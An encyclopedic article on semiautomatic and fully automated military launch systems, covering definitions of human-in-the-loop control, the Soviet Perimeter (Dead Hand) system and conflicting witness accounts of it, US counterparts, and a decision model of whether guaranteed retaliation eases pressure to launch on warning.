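# Semiautomatic and fully automated military launch systems: human judgement under stress, time pressure and incomplete information

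## What semiautomatic and fully automated mean in a launch decision

A military launch system consists of the sensors, computers, communication links, procedures and people through which an armed force learns of an attack, decides whether to use force and fires its weapons. In a semiautomatic system, machines sense, assess or transmit, but only a person can decide to use force. Once someone activates a fully automated system, it can use force without further human decision. The distinction applies to both air defence batteries and nuclear arsenals, but it matters most for nuclear weapons because a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war and nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

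Since the late 1950s, planners of nuclear forces have had to trade speed against certainty. Missiles arrive within minutes, and sensors sometimes produce false alarms. A leader who waits for better information may lose the weapons or communications needed to respond. This creates decision pressure, the push to choose before the facts are clear. Supporters of semiautomatic systems argue that machines can relieve some of that pressure while a person still makes the decision. A fully automated system would remove the pressure by launching without a human decision, and most writers on the subject consider it more dangerous.

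### Five steps from warning to launch

A launch decision consists of several steps:

- Detect: sensors register something, such as the heat of a rocket motor or a radar echo.
- Assess: a person or a machine judges what the signal means, how large the attack is and whether it is real.
- Decide: someone, or something, settles whether to use force.
- Authorise: the decision becomes a valid order and reaches the crews or the weapons.
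- Execute: the weapons launch and fly to their targets.

US doctrine divides the work a little differently. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five official functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Situation monitoring roughly covers detection and assessment, and force direction covers authorisation and execution. Staffs do force management and planning well before a crisis, so these functions fall outside the minute-by-minute sequence. But engineers who automate the decision to launch move it into the planning stage, where people write down the conditions under which the machine will fire.

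Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet launch procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, so some details remain uncertain. The early-warning system generated an alarm and classified it by threat level, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at one or more command centres probably checked the alarm before it reached the General Staff. The duty officer there set up a conference call that is believed to have included the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command, which enabled the launch system without ordering a launch. In peacetime the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order until it received this command. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of an attack,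 normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could also choose not to respond. They therefore gave part of the authorisation before deciding whether to launch, which shows that the order of these steps is a design choice.

Engineers can automate each step separately. In any modern system, satellites and radars detect possible attacks. In the Soviet system, a machine also made a rough assessment by assigning a threat level, and Podvig thinks the most serious alarms may have gone to the General Staff automatically, before people evaluated them. Perimeter, a Soviet backup system, also automated transmission, using special missiles to send the launch command directly to the silos. Even with these steps automated, people still decided whether to launch. The question of whether a launch system is automated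 is therefore useful only when it refers to a specific step.

### Who holds the decision

Whether a launch system is semiautomatic or fully automated depends on who or what decides to use force. If a person must make that decision, the system is semiautomatic, however much of the rest is automated. A decision support system, for instance, automates part of the assessment by giving a person an estimate or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject.

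Military writers often describe the same distinction by where a human sits relative to a loop, the cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone taking part in the individual use of force. These phrases have no agreed legal standing, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out, although states agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026.

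The most influential official definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A semi-autonomous system may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to its target.

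The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, supervised ones as having a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones as having a human out of the loop. The directive places operator-supervised systems in the autonomous category, since they too can engage targets without further input. By the same logic, a launch system with a human on the loop is fully automated, because it can use force without any further human decision.

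One problem with applying the directive to nuclear launch is that its categories depend on who selects the targets, and planners choose the targets of a nuclear strike long before any crisis. If a machine stored a list of those targets and fired by itself when sensors indicated an attack, one could argue, on a literal reading, that the weapon was semi-autonomous, because people had selected every target and the machine had only determined when to fire. Yet no person would have decided to launch. Launch systems therefore have to be classified by who decides to use force.

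The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note that a person can meet this standard by assessing the operational environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The department also exempts some operator-supervised systems from its special senior review, including systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that these fire at materiel and not at people.

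Whether a system is semiautomatic or fully automated depends on its operating rules as well as its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. However, the company's chief executive says the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The human is therefore in the loop because of an operating rule, which a commander can change much faster than an engineer can redesign the drone.

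Such rules were under revision in 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, the US military expects, in new targeting doctrine, to move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. That would shift the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The same month, the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new text was public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are the latest available.

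### Before or after the first explosion

The timing of the decision matters, as well as who makes it. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Retaliation after ride-out means absorbing the attack, then striking back with whatever survives. American and Soviet terms for an intermediate option differ, which has caused considerable confusion.

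During the Cold War, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" and "launch on warning" identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Both meant a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" for a somewhat later response that waited for confirmation. Under the stricter Soviet definition of "launch from under attack", leaders could order a launch only after the first nuclear explosions on their own territory. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, set out the Soviet terms in handwritten notes that Podvig translated for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project.

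| Option | Soviet term | What precedes the launch order | Closest US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | *vstrechnyy udar* | Sensor reports alone | Launch on warning; launch under attack, as the Joint Chiefs defined it |
| Launch from under attack | *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | First nuclear explosions, with the attack still in progress | Launch under attack in Strategic Air Command's sense, though without the same fixed condition |
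| Retaliation after ride-out | *otvetnyy udar* | The attack itself, absorbed | Retaliation after ride-out |

Sources disagree on whether the Soviet Union also relied on launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an older reference page, describes the whole Soviet system as built on it, and Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the practice, argued that it became central as Soviet sensors improved. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the account that Khromov was correcting, also used the term. Khromov maintained that the Soviet Union never relied on it. His version has an insider's precision and agrees with Podvig's description of the equipment, though Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on sensor data alone. Russia's present practice is even less clear.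 Its published doctrine has mentioned the option since 2020, which may describe a plan or may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) found that both Russia and the United States continued to plan for launch on warning.

### How many minutes are left

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may take only 10 to 15 minutes, sometimes less. A leader always has less time than this to decide, because the decision window runs from the warning to the last moment at which a response is still possible. For launch on warning, that moment comes well before impact, since the outgoing missiles must get clear of the explosions. A 1975 study by RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about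 seven minutes after a president's decision.

The radar network that the United States built in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Subtracting seven minutes leaves eight for assessing the warning, reaching the president, consulting and deciding. Satellites that detect a launch within a minute or two raise the remaining time to about 21 minutes for an intercontinental missile. For a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 10 to 15 minutes, even prompt satellite detection leaves between one and six minutes. These are rough upper limits, because checking the warning and assembling the conference call take up part of that time.

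Officials have disagreed about whether this is enough time. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order and launch all the alert bombers and some of the missiles. A critique from inside the Carter administration in the late 1970s conceded that a president could decide within a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

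Soviet leaders had less time to decide than American ones. Podvig attributes this to geography: the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, and its satellites could independently confirm an attack but did not give leaders more time to decide. Under a policy of retaliation after ride-out, leaders can still decide after impact, as long as some weapons, some communications and someone with authority survive. The danger is a decapitating strike, which is meant to prevent any order to retaliate by killing the leadership or cutting its communications.

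### Three hard cases

A system is fully automated if a leader switches it on in a crisis and it then launches when its sensors register an attack. The leader has made a decision, and deciding to deploy the system may be enough to meet the American standard of "appropriate" judgement. But the leader has only approved a rule, which the machine applies to events the leader has not seen, so the deciding step is automated. A homing missile also acts alone after launch, but its operator has already chosen to strike a particular target and only execution remains. Many real weapons fall between these two. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones go on to hunt for single tanks, it is doubtful whether the original decision still covers what they do. Like the leader's switch, the Soviet preliminary command prepared a launch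 in advance, but a person still had to give the launch order afterwards.

If a machine detects and assesses an attack and an officer then has ten seconds to approve the response, the system is semiautomatic, because nothing launches without the officer's approval. But nobody can check a radar track, call another station or consider an innocent explanation in ten seconds, so the officer has to rely on the machine's assessment. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, may then lead the officer to approve the response. Calling the system semiautomatic therefore tells us who decides, but not how well that person can judge. The label also depends on what happens if the officer doesn't respond. If the system fires when the ten seconds run out, the officer can only veto the launch.

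A system that launches unless an officer vetoes it is fully automated, even if the officer has an hour to do so, because the machine makes the decision and the human can only interrupt before it is carried out. This classification doesn't rank systems by safety, since an hour's veto might prevent more mistakes than a ten-second approval. The directive expects the supervisor of an autonomous weapon to be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. With an air defence gun that can mean ceasing fire after the first rounds, but with a ballistic missile the chance to intervene ends at launch. If the officer is dead or the line to the command post is cut, a system that requires approval will not launch, while one that launches unless vetoed will.

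## Perimeter, the Soviet system that stopped short of full automation

Soviet planners thought a war might begin with a decapitating strike on Moscow that left nobody with the authority to approve a launch alive or reachable. They built Perimeter, a backup command system that could carry a launch order to the surviving missiles after the normal chain of command had failed. Most of the evidence suggests that Perimeter passed the decision to a crew in a bunker. But engineers also designed a version that needed no crew, and some former Soviet officials have insisted that it went into service.

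Some of the confusion arises because many writers treat Perimeter and Dead Hand (*Mertvaya Ruka*) as the same thing. Podvig uses Perimeter for the communication system and its special missiles, and Dead Hand for an arrangement in which a reserve command post would order the launch automatically once certain conditions were met. The distinction is useful because there is good evidence that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, and much weaker evidence that it built Dead Hand.

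### Why the Soviet Union built it

In the second half of the 1960s, rival Soviet design bureaus were arguing about which missiles to build and how to use them. A government commission settled the dispute by choosing to ride out an attack and then retaliate. That strategy works only if someone can still send an order after the attack, and some Soviet specialists doubted that anyone could. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with former Soviet officials, reports a calculation by Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the Strategic Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology. Kalashnikov estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The Rocket Forces' own research institute put the figure at 10%. Part of the problem was that a single military communications cable linked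 Moscow with the Far East.

Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer who advised its chiefs on doctrine, recalled that engineers began with a system to prevent unauthorised launches and only then asked how to guarantee a launch. According to Podvig, their design criterion was that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. To guarantee a launch, they sent orders over several channels at once, including telephone and radio, and then added missiles that could broadcast the order from above.

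Sources disagree about when the system came into service. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, told Hines that design work began in the mid-1960s and that the broadcasting missiles were operational by the mid to late 1970s. Thompson (2009), in the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, dates the start of Perimeter to 1985. The dates may refer to different things, since the missiles could have been ready years before the rest of the system.

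### From activation to launch

The fullest public description of the sequence comes from Thompson, whose main informant was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped to build the system. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article for the *New York Times*, adds technical detail from Russians who had designed and operated it, and Podvig explains where the preliminary command fits in. Put together, their accounts give six steps:

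1. **Activation.** In peacetime the system is largely dormant, and a senior official has to switch it on in a crisis. In Podvig's reconstruction, this happens through the preliminary command, which also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met.
2. **Detection.** Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
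3. **Link check.** If the sensors register explosions, the system tests whether any communication link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and if somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the premise that people who can order a counterattack are still alive.
4. **Transfer.** If the links are dead, authority to launch passes directly to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
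5. **Decision.** The people in the bunker launch or do not launch.
6. **Transmission.** Command missiles take off and radio the launch order to the weapons that have survived.

In Blair's slightly different account of activation, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the missile unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. This is probably the same step as the preliminary command, or its immediate consequence, described from further down the chain. However, Blair mentions only the General Staff, while Podvig maintains that the national leadership must authorise the preliminary command.

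Leaders may not realise how serious a step the preliminary command is. Podvig notes that, because it is not a launch order, the threshold for issuing it is not prohibitively high. Leaders could therefore issue it while still unsure whether an attack was under way. Doing so would give the reserve post conditional authority to launch without them.

Because the command missiles had to survive when almost nothing else did, their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, much more than ordinary missile silos could. Engineers also shielded them against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Kataev said that each command missile served a particular group of launchers. According to Blair, the command missiles stood as far as 600 miles from the radio station, some in silos and some on mobile launchers, and would broadcast during a flight of about 30 minutes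 over all the Soviet missile fields. The combat missiles would then fire without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed this on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair's later reconstruction, a simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to the radio station in the Moscow military district, which sent a launch order to a missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which launched and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. The exercise is good evidence that transmission and execution worked automatically over long distances. It is much weaker evidence about how the launch decision would be made, because the General Staff had started the exercise deliberately, and Blair does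 not report whether anyone at the radio station could have refused.

### Did a person have to decide?

Yarynich insisted that a person made the decision to launch. He told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch". He added that Soviet engineers had designed several systems before 1985 that could counterattack without human involvement, but that the high command rejected them all. Blair had earlier described a smaller role for the crew, writing that a small team would need to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought Blair's theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

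The most valuable testimony comes from interviews that the defence contractor BDM conducted for the Pentagon at the end of the Cold War. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reproduces the records, some from tape and some from notes. Four interviewees discussed an automatic trigger for the command missiles and contradicted one another.

| Witness | Post | What he said about an automatic trigger | Record |
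|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Senior staff officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces, responsible for control systems | It was in place, and once activated in a crisis it would launch without anyone pushing a button | Notes, December 1992 |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer, 1964–1990; adviser on doctrine and strategy | The leadership considered the idea and rejected it as too dangerous | Tape, December 1992 |
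| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department, 1967–1985 | It was one of two ways to launch the command missiles | Notes, June 1993 |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, 1976–1992 | He designed it, and it "was never realized" | Notes, September 1993 |

Korobushin's job put him close to the equipment, so he should have known whether the trigger existed, but the way he brought it up is a reason for some caution. The interviewer had asked about Presidential Directive 59, a US policy statement that press accounts associated with early strikes on the Soviet leadership. Korobushin replied that such a plan would have been futile, because Dead Hand would fire every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. Hines later recalled that Korobushin had disclosed the system "somewhat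 spontaneously and with anger". He was explaining to an American why a decapitating strike could not have worked, so he had a motive to make the system sound as formidable as possible. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he answered that the system was not on. That answer is reassuring about peacetime, but it doesn't address an earthquake during a crisis.

Kataev gave the most detailed description. He said the command missiles could be launched from the centre if there was too little time for the normal procedure. Alternatively, a leader could "unblock" them, after which local sensors would fire each missile when they registered the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in atmospheric density from a nuclear strike. He expected all the decision makers to be dead by then. But Kataev was not an independent witness, since he had taken part in the conversation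 with Korobushin six months earlier. By his own account, his department dealt with developing and producing weapons and had no control over what the military did with them. He was therefore better placed to know what industry had built than which mode the armed forces ran it in. He was also answering a question about the missiles, not the trigger, when he said the system was "definitely operational by the early 1980s", although Hines understood both him and Korobushin to mean that the trigger had been deployed too.

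Surikov gave the strongest testimony against the existence of an automatic system, because he was describing the failure of his own project. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, including the seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that his director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved the concept. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. The interviewer inferred that this happened after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff, but the decision may have come years later. Surikov and Yarynich both said that the high command turned down automatic designs, but Surikov's trigger was not necessarily one of those that Yarynich dated to before 1985.

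Surikov's account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's. If Korobushin had advised against the trigger, he could hardly have been telling the truth in 1992 when he said it was in place, unless the military had adopted a different design or changed its mind. Either is possible, because Surikov could speak with authority only about his own design.

Danilevich knew less about the hardware than Korobushin or Surikov, but more about what the General Staff had decided. He had led the team that wrote the General Staff's secret three-volume work on strategy. Hines asked Iurii Kirshin, a retired general, to compare Danilevich with Korobushin. Kirshin considered Danilevich among the best informed people in the armed forces on strategy. He thought Korobushin was technically very knowledgeable but would not necessarily have known the context of the orders he carried out. Kirshin's comparison was about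 doctrine, such as first strikes and selective strikes, so it may not fully apply to a piece of equipment.

Danilevich's account is not entirely consistent. He first described a missile that would launch after a massive hit, confirmed by seismic activity, and signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". When the interviewer objected that someone had to push a button in the comparable American system, Danilevich agreed and explained that the missile was launched and the signal was then transmitted automatically. He may therefore have meant that only the transmission was automatic. Although one phrase on the tape is hard to make out, he was clear that an automatic trigger could cause an accidental nuclear war, "so this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice".

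Written evidence from the period supports him. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that leaders would activate during a "threatening period". They would also notify the adversary, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. According to the same documents, the idea did not have enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated in this mode. In 1985 the head of the Central Committee's military industry department was still complaining that the proposal had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if a fully automatic system had already been operating for several years.

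Hines, writing without these documents, concluded that the command missiles had very probably been deployed and that the trigger had reached the design stage and possibly prototype tests, but that it was unclear whether it was ever fully deployed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) also left the question open when they published the BDM interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, and pointed to two authors, Steven Zaloga and Blair, who believed that the automatic trigger had become operational. Podvig's documents count against that view, because papers that officials wrote at the time deserve more weight than what a few of them remembered later. However, Podvig himself describes the Soviet record as fragmentary.

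The accounts can be partly reconciled if engineers installed some form of automatic trigger but nobody ever activated it. Korobushin could then have been right that the equipment existed, and Podvig could be right that the system never ran in that mode. Surikov and Danilevich would still be wrong, since both said the project went no further than an idea or a design. The simpler explanation is that the high command rejected the trigger and kept the crew.

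Some of the disagreement is also about words. RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a nuclear launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. That description would also fit a launch by a bunker crew acting on its own. Perimeter would be fully automated only if it could launch without any human involvement. On the available evidence, it was a semiautomatic system in which machines determined when a person would receive the authority to launch.

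### The officer in the bunker

Much then depends on the person in the bunker, about whom almost nothing is known. Thompson suggests it might have been a high minister whom the leaders had sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old officer fresh from the military academy. Podvig says it is "unknown" how much freedom the crew would have had.

The officer would know that the leaders had activated the system, that sensors had registered nuclear explosions and that the lines to the General Staff were dead. Together, these are much better evidence of an attack than a radar warning, but they leave out most of what a political leader would want to know before retaliating. The officer might be unable to find out who had attacked or how large the attack was. The leaders might be alive but cut off, or might already have begun to negotiate. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated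 against a single missile, or even a single nuclear detonation, because they might have considered it an accident. An isolated officer would have to make the same judgement without a hotline, a foreign minister or news from abroad.

The officer would also depend on the system that had just transferred launch authority, so if a sensor fault and a communications failure had together produced a false picture, the officer would see it too. A human check is valuable here only if the person can add something to the machine's assessment, such as a call to another command post, a reason for doubt or a willingness to wait. Podvig believes that a launch would still have required someone in the chain of command to assess the situation as a whole, whereas Blair describes a small team following mechanical procedures, which would not have had to assess anything. The same crew could fit either description,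 depending on its orders.

Training would probably push the officer towards launching. Armed forces train missile crews to carry out valid orders quickly and without debate, since a crew that might refuse weakens the threat to retaliate. Here, the leaders would have authorised a launch in advance, and their conditions would appear to have been met. Thompson asked Yarynich whether anyone would do anything but launch if they were alone underground, with a checklist to follow and every sign that the enemy had destroyed their country and everyone they knew.

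Yarynich shook his head. "I cannot say if I would push the button," he replied. He had served for 30 years in the Rocket Forces and the General Staff, had helped to build the system and was defending it at the time as a safeguard against error. His answer, given in a Washington restaurant, is one man's guess about himself, and we can't infer from it how a crew would have behaved. But it suggests that he saw the final step as a real decision whose outcome the designers had not settled. If the high command had wanted certain retaliation above all else, the automatic trigger would have served it better.

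### American counterparts

The United States had most of the same components but combined them differently. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put radio transmitters on Minuteman missiles to broadcast launch orders to Strategic Air Command's forces if other links had failed. This was the closest American equivalent to the Soviet command missiles, and Danilevich believed that the Americans had built theirs first. His interviewer pointed out that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket.

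The United States also developed seismic and radiation sensors, mainly to monitor nuclear tests and explosions around the world. According to Thompson, it never connected them to the communication rockets to form a system that could retaliate by itself, because it feared accidents. It relied on aircraft instead. From 1961 to 1990, an airborne command post known as Looking Glass was always in flight, and its crew could send the launch order to the missile silos if an attack had destroyed the command centres on the ground.

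Thompson considers that this arrangement relied more on people and less on machines than Perimeter did, which is fair as far as the equipment goes, but the two systems had similar rules. Blair wrote that American commanders had held authority, delegated in advance, to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter used two almost identical conditions, but sensors and a link check determined whether they were met before an officer became involved, whereas American officers made that judgement themselves.

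Neither arrangement is obviously safer. Unlike an automatic link check, an experienced commander in an aircraft can question an ambiguous report. But Blair thought the American approach distributed launch authority more widely, and every additional person who can order a launch without the president is another possible source of error or disobedience. The Soviet design kept the reserve post locked until the leaders had issued the preliminary command. Blair criticised both arrangements and urged Washington to withdraw any authority to launch without explicit permission from civilian leaders.

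### Perimeter today

Very little is publicly known about Perimeter's present condition. In 1993 Blair reported that Russia was modernising it and keeping it on combat alert. By 2009, Yarynich had told Thompson that upgrades were continuing, and Podvig had called the system "just another cog in the machine". That autumn, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quoted an assessment that it was still in place but "on lower alert". Thompson warned that nobody in the United States, Blair included, had up-to-date information.

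The most recent careful treatment is Podvig's, from February 2025. He accepts that Russia's procedure may differ in some respects from the Soviet one, but argues that the main reasons for the Soviet choices still apply. This suggests that the basic arrangement has survived, though he presents that as an inference. In 2024 Russia amended its nuclear doctrine to add reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means" to the circumstances in which it may use nuclear weapons. The amendment has no direct bearing on who would decide whether to launch if the leadership were dead.

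More specific claims are conjecture, including claims that Perimeter now has a working automatic mode, that it is permanently switched on or that new software has replaced the bunker crew. Observers abroad would also struggle to detect such a change, because the same sensors, radio links and command missiles could be used with or without an officer's decision to launch. Russia could test all of them, as the Soviet Union did in 1984, without revealing whether the system required that decision.

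## Does guaranteed retaliation reduce the pressure to decide?

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made a hasty Soviet launch less likely. He argued that if the country could retaliate even after its leaders were dead, they would not have to launch on an uncertain alarm. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson the same explanation, saying the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". When a radar picked up something ambiguous, the leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, the system would stand down.

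The argument applies to any semiautomatic backup, and it has four premises:

1. Leaders rush because they fear that an attack will take away their power to retaliate.
2. A semiautomatic backup secures that power.
3. The leaders know about the backup and believe that it works.
4. Nuclear explosions at home are easier to confirm than missile launches on another continent.

If all four are true, leaders can wait for explosions before they decide.

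### When launching at once looks better than waiting

Suppose an alarm sounds and a leader can either launch at once or wait for confirmation. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, and s the chance that the country can still retaliate after waiting. V is the loss from failing to retaliate against a real attack, and C is the loss from launching on a false alarm.

A leader who launches at once loses C if the alarm is false, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. A leader who waits loses V if the attack is real and destroys the power to retaliate, so the expected loss is p(1 − s)V. Launching at once looks better only if waiting has the larger expected loss, which is the case when

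p/(1 − p) > C/((1 − s)V)

The left side is the odds that the alarm is real. Nobody has measured the quantities on the right, so the figures below are only illustrative. They use C = 10V, which means the leader considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate.

| Chance that retaliation survives waiting (s) | Odds needed to justify launching at once | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
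| 0 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 20 to 1 | 95.2% |
| 0.8 | 50 to 1 | 98.0% |
| 0.95 | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |

A rise from 95.2% to 99.5% means that the odds of a real attack must be ten times as high to justify a launch. When s is 0.5, a leader could launch despite almost a 5% chance that the alarm was false, but when s is 0.95, even a 1% chance would be a reason to wait.

The backup would have a larger effect on a leader who considers the two losses equal. For that leader, the threshold rises from 66.7% to 95.2% as s goes from 0.5 to 0.95. This fits Zheleznyakov's remark about hotheads, since a guarantee of retaliation would most restrain the leaders who most want to hit back.

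The formula assumes that a prompt launch always succeeds. If some missiles would fail or be too late anyway, the leader gives up less by waiting, and the threshold is higher still. The formula also assumes the fourth premise, that waiting settles whether the attack is real. The leader acts on their own estimate of s, formed within a few minutes, which may be far from the true figure.

### If retaliation is worth nothing

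One objection is that V may be zero. Once the warheads have exploded, deterrence has failed, and retaliation would kill millions of people without saving those already dead. A leader who accepted this would never have a reason to launch at once, however convincing the alarm. That leader would not feel the pressure that Yarynich described, so a backup would have no pressure to relieve. The same is nearly true if V is small. If C is 100 times V and s is 0.5, the threshold is 99.5%.

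Yarynich and Zheleznyakov could reply that their argument concerns what leaders want, rightly or wrongly. Leaders might want to punish the attacker, destroy the weapons it has held back or keep a promise to their own armed forces. Zheleznyakov assured them that "there still would be revenge". If this calms leaders during a false alarm, it prevents a war even if revenge has no value.

However, a backup that raises s from 0.5 to 0.95 also nearly doubles the chance of a retaliatory strike during a real attack. Anyone who thinks such a strike would be pointless slaughter has to count this as a harm and weigh it against the mistaken launches that the backup prevents. The balance depends partly on whether assured retaliation makes a real attack less likely, which the formula leaves out because it begins with the alarm.

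### The backup's own risk

A backup can also cause a mistaken launch. Suppose, again for illustration, that leaders would launch on 1% of grave false alarms without a backup and on 0.1% with one. Over 1,000 such alarms, the backup would prevent nine of the leaders' ten mistaken launches. If they activated it once per alarm, it would reduce the total number of mistaken launches only if it launched without an attack in fewer than about 0.9% of activations.

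Engineers compared the acceptable chance of an unauthorised launch to that of an asteroid collision, but that doesn't mean they could easily meet this standard, because a misfire here would follow an activation that the leaders had approved. It would also be hard to show that a backup met the standard. Engineers would need about 330 realistic activations without a misfire to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.9%, and they can't reproduce a nuclear crisis 330 times. Leaders would switch the backup on during a crisis, and Blair wrote of Perimeter that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly increased in those conditions.

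Leaders might also switch the backup on more often than the calculation assumes, because the preliminary command was easier to issue than a launch order. If they activated it ten times for every grave false alarm, as a precaution during tense weeks, the acceptable misfire rate would fall to about 0.09%.

### Whether Soviet leaders were under this pressure

Podvig's account of the Soviet posture is the main evidence against the first premise, at least for the Soviet Union. Podvig argues that the strategic forces' only mission was retaliation, so they were never under "use them or lose them" pressure. The military expected to lose most of its land-based launchers and planned accordingly. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that would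 be satisfied with a limited strike can therefore have a high s even if it loses most of its missiles.

Soviet planners considered and rejected launch on warning when they first examined nuclear strategy seriously. One reason, according to Podvig, was that American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike. The early-warning system produced false alarms in January 1978 and March 1979, but neither set off the procedure for a retaliatory launch. Perimeter was not yet in service at the time, according to Thompson's dating.

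Perimeter therefore can't have introduced the option of waiting, though it helped make that option workable. Podvig's evidence weakens the claim that Perimeter freed the leaders from having to launch on warning, but it supports the broader idea that leaders can wait if they are sure of retaliation.

The pressure may also have grown by the time Perimeter was ready. In December 1983, the United States began to install highly accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Thompson reports that Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was moving from retaliating after riding out an attack to launching from under attack. Leaders would have had to decide quickly once the first warheads had exploded, so some of the pressure to decide had moved from before the first explosion to just after it.

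### Secrecy and belief

The third premise is hard to test because the Soviet military told so few people about Perimeter. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when it was created, told Thompson he had never heard of it. Keeping the system secret from Americans does not by itself contradict the argument, since only Soviet leaders had to feel reassured. But neither Yarynich, a communications specialist, nor Zheleznyakov would have been on the conference call in which the leaders would have decided. Thompson quotes no Soviet leader who said the system made waiting easier.

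Guy Raz, who interviewed Thompson for a 2009 radio programme carried by KPBS, doubted the explanation. The United States had publicised its missile defence programme as a deterrent, and Raz found it odd that the Soviet Union had not publicised Perimeter in the same way. Thompson answered that Soviet officials were extremely secretive, that the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick the system, and that its purpose was to restrain Moscow. Thompson concluded that "overall, it made us safer".

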